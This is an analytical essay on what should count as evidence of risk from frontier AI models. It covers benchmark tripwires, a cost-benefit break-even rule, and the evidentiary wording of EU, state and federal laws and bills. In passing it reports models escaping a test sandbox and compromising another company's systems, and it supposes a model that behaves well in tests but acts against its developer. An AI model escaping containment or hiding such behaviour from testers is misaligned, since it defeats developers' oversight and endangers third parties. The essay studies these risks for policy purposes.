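# What Should Count as Evidence of Risk from Frontier AI

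## What a tripwire is and how much proof it can ask for

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments and the companies that build these models have written laws and policies that take effect when a condition is met, such as a high test score, an accident, a warning from experts, or a successful attack on a model's safeguards. A tripwire is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges a developer or a government to act once it is met. Most of the harms that tripwires address have never happened, so whoever writes one has to choose an evidentiary standard, meaning how strong the support for a claim must be before someone may or must act on it.

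On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and published the model's results on 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing earns little (four statements allow 16 combinations, and ten allow 1,024). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI had set its trigger at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio, the independent evaluator that wrote the questions, had found in April 2026 that the earlier GPT-5.5 already beat every expert who took the test, with a score of 52.0%.

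On release day, the public had not yet used Astra. Whether its danger was "known" depends on the claim. The test shows that the model outscores virologists on these questions, but it does not settle whether the model would help an untrained person make a pathogen. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Written answers do not show whether a beginner has the manual skill for laboratory work or could get access to a laboratory.

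Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four biological tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it "precautionarily" as High, the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help towards known severe threats. OpenAI added that laboratory studies of uplift (how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it) might change that conclusion. One of the three passes depends on how refusals are scored. On a test of tacit knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts them as correct to avoid underestimating the model, and that choice is already a decision about how much proof to require.

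Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" only for capabilities. A tripwire is the first half of an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays release or further development until they are. One proposed X is the ability to advise as well as a human expert, giving someone with a college education, a moderate budget and no relevant expertise a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Developers have to choose X early because some protections, such as securing a model against state-backed thieves, take a long time to prepare. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, also warns that many potential risks have not emerged yet but could emerge quickly. The definition above is wider than Karnofsky's because accidents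 and expert warnings can also trigger an if-then commitment.

Nobody can run the decisive test of that capability, which would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they make a weapon. Karnofsky proposes the nearest safe substitute, called a limit eval, in which an amateur tries to complete an equally difficult but harmless task with the model's help. A model could pass and still add no danger in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. At that point, Karnofsky would have the developer assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act.

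### Hazard, capability, propensity, exposure and risk

When people disagree about AI risk, often one is talking about what a model can do and the other about what will happen. We can use five terms to distinguish these.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a pathogen or a model that can explain how to grow one. Capability is what a model can do when someone gets the most out of it, and propensity is what it tends to do. Tests show that the two can differ. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which a model has to design genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies that sell DNA. A version of the model without refusal training succeeded on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused the task outright.

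If the worry is misuse, that refusal is only as good as its resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Propensity matters much more if the worry is loss of control, meaning that a model acts outside the limits set by its developer or user in a way they did not intend. OpenAI wanted to know whether its monitoring would catch Astra attacking a decoy computer system. Its researchers had to instruct the model to attack because it had a low propensity to do so unasked. They therefore learned something about capability and monitoring, but rather little about what Astra would do on its own.

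Exposure covers the conditions that connect a hazard to harm: how many people can reach the model, what they want, what materials they can buy, and how well everyone else defends themselves. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability tests miss exposure, and that government institutes may have to assess it because companies are badly placed to do so. Exposure also changes in response to the hazard. Karnofsky points out that if a model became very good at fraud, early incidents might push banks to invest in detection, which would prevent much of the damage.

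Risk combines all of these into the probability and severity of harm, as defined in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition for frontier AI to the broader one in ISO 31000, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers opportunities as well as harms. On the narrower definition, a very capable model that few people can access can pose less risk than a less capable model that everybody can access.

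A known potential risk is a harm that has not yet happened but has enough evidence behind it that others expect someone to act. "Potential" describes the harm, and "known" describes the evidence. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam, for example, knows of a potential flood. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in its definition of a frontier model, which includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows which models have them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists models that found and exploited unknown software flaws among the risks that were hypothetical in 2023 but have since become "serious, documented concerns". Whether a harm without such a record is a known potential risk depends on what counts as enough evidence.

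### Five evidentiary standards

It can mean at least five things, here from the least demanding to the most.

| Standard | What someone has to show | In the virology case |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | A coherent story in which the harm occurs | A chatbot might coach a would-be attacker |
| Not ruled out | That existing tests do not exclude the danger | The model scores too well for anyone to say it could not help |
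| Foreseeable on stated evidence | A written route from model to harm, with support for each step that others can check | Test scores, plus trials in which beginners do better laboratory work with the model |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | Evidence that puts the odds in favour of the claim |
| Has happened | An actual case | An outbreak that investigators trace to a model's help |

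Almost anything meets the "conceivable" standard, so it is nearly useless as a tripwire. Karnofsky limits speculation by mostly considering abilities that at least some humans already have.

Companies have acted on risks they could not rule out. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 was its label for protections against models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to do this, but still thought the decision largely justified. Both judgements can be right because the standard for acting was so low. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out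 critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. The system card a few weeks later stated that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the company had acted on the weaker claim while it gathered support for the stronger one.

The problem with this standard is that a developer's ignorance can be enough to set off the tripwire, since a developer with bad tests can't rule out any danger. Easy tests were enough to rule out a danger while models failed them. Once models pass, developers lose that simple method, and the tripwire goes off for nearly every new release.

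Under the standard "foreseeable on stated evidence", somebody has to give reasons that others can challenge. (California's law on frontier models also uses the word "foreseeable".) Anthropic made roughly this type of judgement about its model Mythos 5.1. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It kept its existing biological safeguards on the public version.

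"More likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil courts. Applying it to AI requires specifying what has to be more likely than not. Researchers might think it 60% likely that a model can give a beginner real help with an attack, but put the chance of an attack in the coming year far below 1%. Those estimates would set off a tripwire on the capability but not one on the harm, which may never go off in time to prevent it.

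Waiting until a harm has happened removes most of the doubt. Waiting may be tolerable for fraud, where the first cases are small and banks can adapt, but the first engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe.

### The two errors and the break-even rule

A decision-maker can go wrong by acting on a false alarm or by missing a real danger. A stricter standard of proof means fewer false alarms but more misses, and only better evidence reduces both. Singer and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a premature response may entrench ineffective policies and a late one may leave society open to serious harm. How strict the standard should be depends on how much harm each error would do.

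Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L the loss if it occurs, C the cost of acting, and f the share of the risk that the action removes. Without action, the expected loss is p × L. With action, the probability falls to (1 − f) × p, and the total bill is (1 − f) × p × L + C. Acting is the cheaper course when

(1 − f) × p × L + C < p × L,

which simplifies to

**p × f × L > C.**

The break-even probability is therefore C / (f × L). Karnofsky makes the same point when he says that protections should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the delay to useful applications as part of the cost.

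Suppose a developer can halve the risk by spending $50 million to delay a release and strengthen its safeguards. Then C / f is $100 million. If the harm would cost $1 billion, acting pays once its probability exceeds 10%. If it would cost $100 billion, acting pays above 0.1%. With the same C and f, "more likely than not" is the right standard only for a loss of about $200 million. If the developer applied that standard to the $100 billion harm, it would reject the $50 million measure at a probability of 49%, even though the measure would reduce the expected loss by more than $24 billion.

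The rule uses the probability of the harm, which in the virology case comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the model gives beginners real help, a 5% chance that someone then makes a determined attempt with it, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is 0.3%, which is enough to justify the $50 million measure against a $100 billion loss but far too little against a $1 billion one. Doubt about the first step alone does not decide the matter. If its probability were 30%, the product would be 0.15%, still enough against the $100 billion loss.

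An expensive precaution may not be justified even when the possible loss is large. If the action were a long halt that cost $5 billion and again halved the risk, the break-even probability for the $100 billion loss would rise to 10%. For a $1 billion loss, the halt would not be worth its cost even if the loss were certain. The share f can also be small for reasons outside the developer's control. Holding back one model removes only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can do with search engines and models already on the market.

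The rule requires a value for p, which often nobody knows. If one careful analyst estimates 0.01% and another 1%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 0.1% threshold, and the formula gives no way to choose between them. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where possible, but for some risks they find the error bars unacceptably large and would use written scenarios instead. The share f is nearly as uncertain. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio was unsure whether the model's safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

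Irreversible losses fit the formula badly too, because it treats one loss of $100 billion as equal to a hundred separate losses of $1 billion. A society can recover from each of the small losses, but perhaps not from the large one. Similarly, a developer can lift a delay if new trials come out well, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. This difference is a reason to act somewhat below the break-even point, and the precautionary principle, an older doctrine about acting before proof, draws on it. Delays also cause irreversible harm, though, such as when a treatment reaches patients a year late.

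C falls largely on the developer and its customers, while L falls mostly on everyone else. A company that expected to bear 1% of a $100 billion loss and considered only its own losses would put L at $1 billion and wait for a probability of 10%, a hundred times the right figure for society. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk levels an important political question that governments had so far left to the companies.

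Estimates of p, f and L rest on four main kinds of evidence. Capability tests, from question sets to controlled trials with human beginners, show what a model can do or help people do. Red-team findings come from testers who try to make a model or its safeguards fail, and these findings mostly inform estimates of f. Incident reports record what has gone wrong. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Expert judgement, including structured forecasts, supplies a figure for p when there are few or no cases to count.

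## What laws and bills require before an AI risk counts

Laws and bills on frontier AI define when a risk counts with words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent", not with a stated probability. The wording mostly gets stricter as the required action becomes more burdensome. A duty to look for a risk can start from little more than a suspicion, while an order to withdraw a model usually needs much stronger evidence. The break-even rule supports this pattern, because a less burdensome measure is worth taking at a lower probability. The laws and bills still differ on how strict the test for stopping a model should be and who has to be convinced.

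### Europe: possible and reasonably foreseeable risks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, separately from the general-purpose models they may contain. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of these "high-risk" systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider must therefore address a risk that has never materialised if a reasonable provider would expect it, and must document the process. Of the five standards, this is "foreseeable on stated evidence".

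Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, and to reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. The article covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information so, read literally, it excludes a serious risk that a provider could avoid only by not selling the system.

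Article 9 does not bind frontier models as such. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed most of the high-risk duties until at least December 2027. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

For the most capable general-purpose models, those rules address "systemic risk". Under Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, systemic risks include "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in relation to major accidents and public health and safety. The recital also mentions models that lower the barriers to developing weapons. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The duty comes from Article 55, which obliges developers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks". "Possible" is a weaker standard than "foreseeable", so a developer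 has to start looking for risks before it has much evidence of them.

Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, agree to list the risks that could stem from their models, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). They then decide which of these risks are systemic. Four risks go on the list whatever the evidence: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers write scenarios, gather evidence and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may go ahead only if it is acceptable with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do.

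Under the Code, therefore, a risk counts at the first stage if it is "conceivable" and at the last stage, roughly, if it has not been ruled out. A signatory needs a positive reason to proceed, whereas most of the American texts let a developer proceed unless someone else has a positive reason to stop it. The Code is less strict in practice than this suggests, because developers make the first judgement about their own models.

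### The states: foreseeable and material risks

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

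In US law, a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would anticipate harm of that type. That person need not predict who will misuse a model or which pathogen they will use. A danger supported only by a hypothetical scenario does not qualify, but there is no minimum probability. A house fire is foreseeable even though it is very unlikely in any given year. Foreseeability also depends on what is known, so a new test result can make a danger foreseeable. Avoiding tests should give a developer little legal protection if the court compares it with a reasonable developer, who would have tested.

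"Material" adds a requirement about size, but SB 53 does not define the word. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. If courts followed that approach here, a 0.3% chance of a $100 billion loss could easily be material, because the expected loss is $300 million, but it might not count if they took "material" to mean "fairly likely". I expect "material" to cause more trouble than "foreseeable", because catastrophic risks typically combine a low probability with a very large loss. "Materially contribute" is a separate requirement about causation that excludes cases where the model's help made no real difference.

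SB 53 also leaves out risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". (Foundation models are the broad class of general models that includes frontier models.) This is a test of marginal risk with an unusual baseline, because a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions but not a rival's chatbot.

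Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. As a result, a capability counts only if someone connects it to a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A high score on a virology test only partly establishes that connection.

Meeting the definition has mild consequences. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that includes their thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and they must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. "Could pose" is an easy standard to meet, which suits a duty to check. The law does not forbid the release of a model, even one that its own developer considers a catastrophic risk. It protects certain employees who report concerns if they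 have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if they turn out to be wrong.

New York's legislature at first went further. Its RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred some model releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It applied to releases that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" suggests comparing the risk with the cost of avoiding it, so it is closer to the break-even rule than "foreseeable" is.

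The same version used the phrase "demonstrable evidence" only in its rules on reporting incidents. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counted as an incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The evidence had to be fairly strong, but it only had to show that the risk had increased. A developer would therefore have had to report such a theft even if a disaster was still very unlikely.

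Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". The amended act uses the "foreseeable and material" definition and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, under which a finding of unreasonable risk would have barred release.

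CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes Illinois's SB 315 among the state measures that show an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The bill's threshold for what counts as an AI risk is probably about the same as the California law's.

### Washington: secret tests and a weighing of benefits

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 instead sets its threshold by classified benchmarking, so the threshold depends on how a model performs on tests that the public cannot see. The order followed a fight inside the administration. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the split over an unsigned draft in May: former AI czar David Sacks favoured little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on advanced models, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles preferred voluntary previews for the government.

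Officials can apply a secret benchmark quickly, and developers cannot easily train their models to do well or badly on it. However, a benchmark measures capability rather than risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given score is meant to show only that a risk is "not ruled out" or to meet a much stricter standard.

The main federal bill uses California's terms. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 after circulating a discussion draft. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the draft. However, a capability finding alone would not meet the bill's definition of risk.

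The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk largely copies SB 53. However, it adds cyber weapons and changes "expert-level" help with a weapon to "assistance that is not publicly available". The new wording may create a loophole. The bill keeps California's rule that a developer can't excuse providing dangerous *information* by pointing out that a rival's AI model also provides it. But if a rival's public chatbot already offers the same *assistance*, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available and so falls outside the definition.

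The bill goes beyond California by setting a level of safety. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed private verifiers would judge whether the very largest developers meet this standard.

This definition resembles the break-even rule, but it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, while the break-even rule compares the cost of each extra precaution with the risk it removes. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion and has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk. A $50 million safeguard that halved the probability would save $2.5 billion in expected losses, fifty times its cost, but on a literal reading the definition does not require it because the model already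 passes. The definition is therefore most lenient towards very useful models, which are also likely to be the most capable ones.

A verifier applying the test will also tend to find that the benefits outweigh the risks if only well-supported numbers count. A developer can document anticipated benefits with sales and customer surveys, while the risk estimate may rest on a probability that careful analysts put anywhere between 0.01% and 1%.

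The bill has a separate procedure for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model, including its development and its use inside the company, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary always starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that such a risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close to wait. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and it requires a written finding that gives its factual basis.

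A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order", a phrase the bill does not define. Federal procurement rules use "adequate evidence" for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". If officials and courts read the bill that way, the government could act on serious but disputed evidence.

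A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. This review is deferential, so a judge mainly checks whether the Secretary had lawful and sensible reasons. If one competent analyst put the risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, an order that relied on the higher estimate and explained why would probably survive.

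These rules reduce the harm from missed dangers but lead to more false alarms. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it, so a company could lose the use of a model for weeks with no other review outside the Commerce Department. The time limits keep a mistaken order from becoming permanent, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

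### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed a stricter test for blocking a model. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic called the draft a version of proposals it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The harm would have to exceed the usual thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

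The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. In US civil cases, the side that brings the case normally has to show that its claims are more likely than not to be true. If that default applied, Commerce would have to convince a judge that a foreseeable and imminent risk probably existed. That is a lower bar than proving that a catastrophe was probable, but considerably higher than the one in the FRONTIER Act. Judges would have to decide for themselves between one analyst's estimate of 0.01% and another's of 1%.

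Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also direct the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model. In the terms of the break-even rule, the draft includes the cost C but leaves out the expected benefit p × f × L. A judge would still hear about the danger when deciding whether it was imminent, but the developer's lawyers could argue against an order by pointing out that the draft lists only the harm from blocking.

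The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and would give Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce would depend partly on evaluators for evidence about what happens inside a company, so weak inspection would leave the government with little evidence to meet a strict test in court. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

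Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted a reasonable balance. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length. Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. But he conceded that too strict a test would leave the government unable to use the power in a real emergency. He also said that the harm thresholds came from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

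Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz thinks the government should block a model first and debate the decision afterwards, under a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge. The government had already stopped one Anthropic model, Fable 5, without such a procedure. Mowshowitz takes the possibility of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

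I find the critics more convincing on the order of events than on the role of the courts. Independent judges are a sensible protection against a government that might use safety as a pretext, but they can provide that protection even if the model is unavailable while the parties argue. A bill could allow a short suspension on modest evidence, then require the government to meet a much stricter test to extend it, with no deference from the court. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act does quite this.

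In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its limits on state law were too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that reproduces the statement. He said the company would support mandatory testing and audits, and rules under which serious safety risks could delay or block a release.

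### Why "imminent" is hard to meet

A danger is "foreseeable" if people can see it coming, "material" if it is big enough to matter, and "imminent" if it is close in time. Urgency and strong evidence usually arrive together in a case like a burning building, but for many AI risks they do not. Requiring a risk to be imminent can therefore block action on a danger that is well supported by evidence but not close.

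Suppose a model can help a beginner make a pathogen. Someone who started today might need months to get materials and learn the techniques. The harm would be close in the ordinary sense only when that person was nearly ready to release the pathogen. By then, restricting the model would achieve little because the attacker would already have its advice. The best time to act is before the model is released, when the harm is furthest away.

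Suppose the earlier invented figure, a 0.3% chance of a $100 billion loss, is a yearly risk. A measure that halves it saves an expected $150 million over a year, which easily justifies a cost of $50 million. If "imminent" meant within the next 90 days, the probability that counts would fall to about 0.074% and the expected saving to about $37 million, so the measure would no longer be worth its cost even though the danger was the same.

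Hidden dangers are even harder to predict. A model could behave well in tests but act against its developer in some rare situation, and there might be no sign of when that situation would arise. The government could then have decent evidence of the flaw without any evidence of when the model would act on it.

Much depends on whether the harm must be imminent or only the risk. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that could help with an attack next year arguably poses a present risk of a future harm. Environmental law supports this reading. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that an "imminent" endangerment from waste requires a threat that exists now, although its effects may come later. But on this reading, almost any catastrophic risk from an existing model would be imminent, and the word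 would add very little. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a word redundant, so a developer would have a good argument for a narrower one.

The workplace-safety law that Cimino invoked is a basis for a better definition of "imminent." It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, *or before ordinary enforcement procedures can remove them*. By that standard, an AI risk would be imminent if waiting for the normal process meant losing the chance to prevent the harm. Publishing a model's weights would often qualify, even if the first attack was years away, because nobody can take the weights back.

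### The virology score under each text

The table applies each text to GPT-6 Astra's score on the virology test. No court has ruled on a case like this, so the results are judgements about how each text would probably apply.

| Text | Test | Nearest standard | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Foreseeable on stated evidence | None, unless the model is part of a high-risk system |
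| EU rules for general-purpose models, with the Code | Possible systemic risks, which must be acceptable | Conceivable to start assessing, close to "not ruled out" for going ahead | The developer must assess biological risk anyway, but now needs a better case for release |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (probably also SB 315) | Foreseeable and material risk | Foreseeable on stated evidence | Helps to meet the test, but the developer may still release the model |
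| RAISE Act as first passed | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Foreseeable, weighed against the cost of avoiding it | Could support a ban on release if safeguards were weak |
| Executive order of June 2 | Classified benchmarking | Not public | Depends on the government's own tests |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary rules | Benefits outweigh foreseeable and material risk | Foreseeable, weighed against benefits | Raises the estimate of risk, but large benefits could outweigh it |
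| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, plus urgency | Not enough alone |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk, with no deference to the government | More likely than not that such a risk exists | Almost certainly not enough |

To get an emergency order, the government would need evidence for the steps between the score and an attack. A trial in which beginners did much better laboratory work with the model would help, as would a jailbreak that reliably defeated its safeguards. Neither would show that anyone was planning an attack. Evidence of a plan would more likely come from intelligence agencies or the police than from a developer's tests, so under a narrow reading of "imminent", the tripwire would depend on whether those agencies found the attacker in time.

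## The dispute over proof before action, and precedents from other fields

The laws and bills on frontier AI came out of an argument over whether governments should regulate a harm that nobody has yet observed. California had that argument in 2024 over SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar damage. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, as Bustamante reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

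### The case for a high standard

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had written to Newsom in August to oppose the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then told the Speaker of the Assembly that there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law.

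They expected that a rule written before any harm had been observed would not work as intended. Lofgren complained that the bill relied on guidance and standard tests that did not exist yet. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, disputed this in *Setting the Record Straight*. Lofgren and Eshoo added that a California limit on open models, whose weights anyone can download, would not stop people from publishing them in another state. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

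They also thought the bill would entrench the largest companies. If only a few firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators. Small companies would suffer indirectly, because developers liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing the open models that small companies build on.

Their third worry was harm to innovation. Lofgren doubted that entrepreneurs would build products on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and pointed out that Meta had withheld some models from Europe because of rules Lofgren called precautionary.

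Newsom (2024) accepted only part of this. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, while applying strict rules to even the most basic uses of large ones. Of the five evidentiary standards, Newsom's is closest to "foreseeable on stated evidence", while Lofgren's contrast between "hypothetical" and "demonstrable" risks is closer to "has happened".

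Wiener replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that Newsom's veto message had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's demand for safety protocols, since the bill's main effect would have been to make developers adopt them.

### How well the premises hold up

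Governments sometimes regulate harmless things, but perhaps less often than critics suggest. For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged only four to be clear false alarms. The agency favours precaution, and many of the other cases were undecided rather than proven dangers, so the true share could be higher. Still, the result counts against the view that early rules usually turn out to be unnecessary.

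Lofgren's claim about the evidence was fair in August 2024 but was soon out of date. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise the state. By June 2025, their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) could cite an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. None of this was evidence of casualties, but a legislature waiting for better evidence of dangerous capabilities would have had it in less than a year. Newsom's complaint about large models has held up better. The report notes that DeepSeek's R1 showed that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling.

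The argument about entrenchment is weaker. The $100 million threshold spared small developers from the bill's direct duties, and Google opposed the bill, which would be odd if it mainly protected companies like Google. Google's opposition is not conclusive, though, because a company can dislike a rule that also hurts its competitors. The effect on open models is a more serious concern. A developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The bill limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but the threat of liability could still have discouraged open releases.

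Inaction can entrench problems too. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built early protocols for a small, trusted community. In 1988, a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial and grew harder to change.

Nobody can measure how much SB 1047 would have slowed innovation, because it never took effect. Meta's decision is evidence that regulation can delay products, but that dispute was mostly about using Europeans' personal data for training, not about catastrophic risk. California's leading companies have continued to release stronger models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which suggests they can comply with disclosure duties and still make progress. This is much weaker evidence about the effects of liability or a ban on risky releases, because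 SB 53 includes neither.

### Rules that produce evidence

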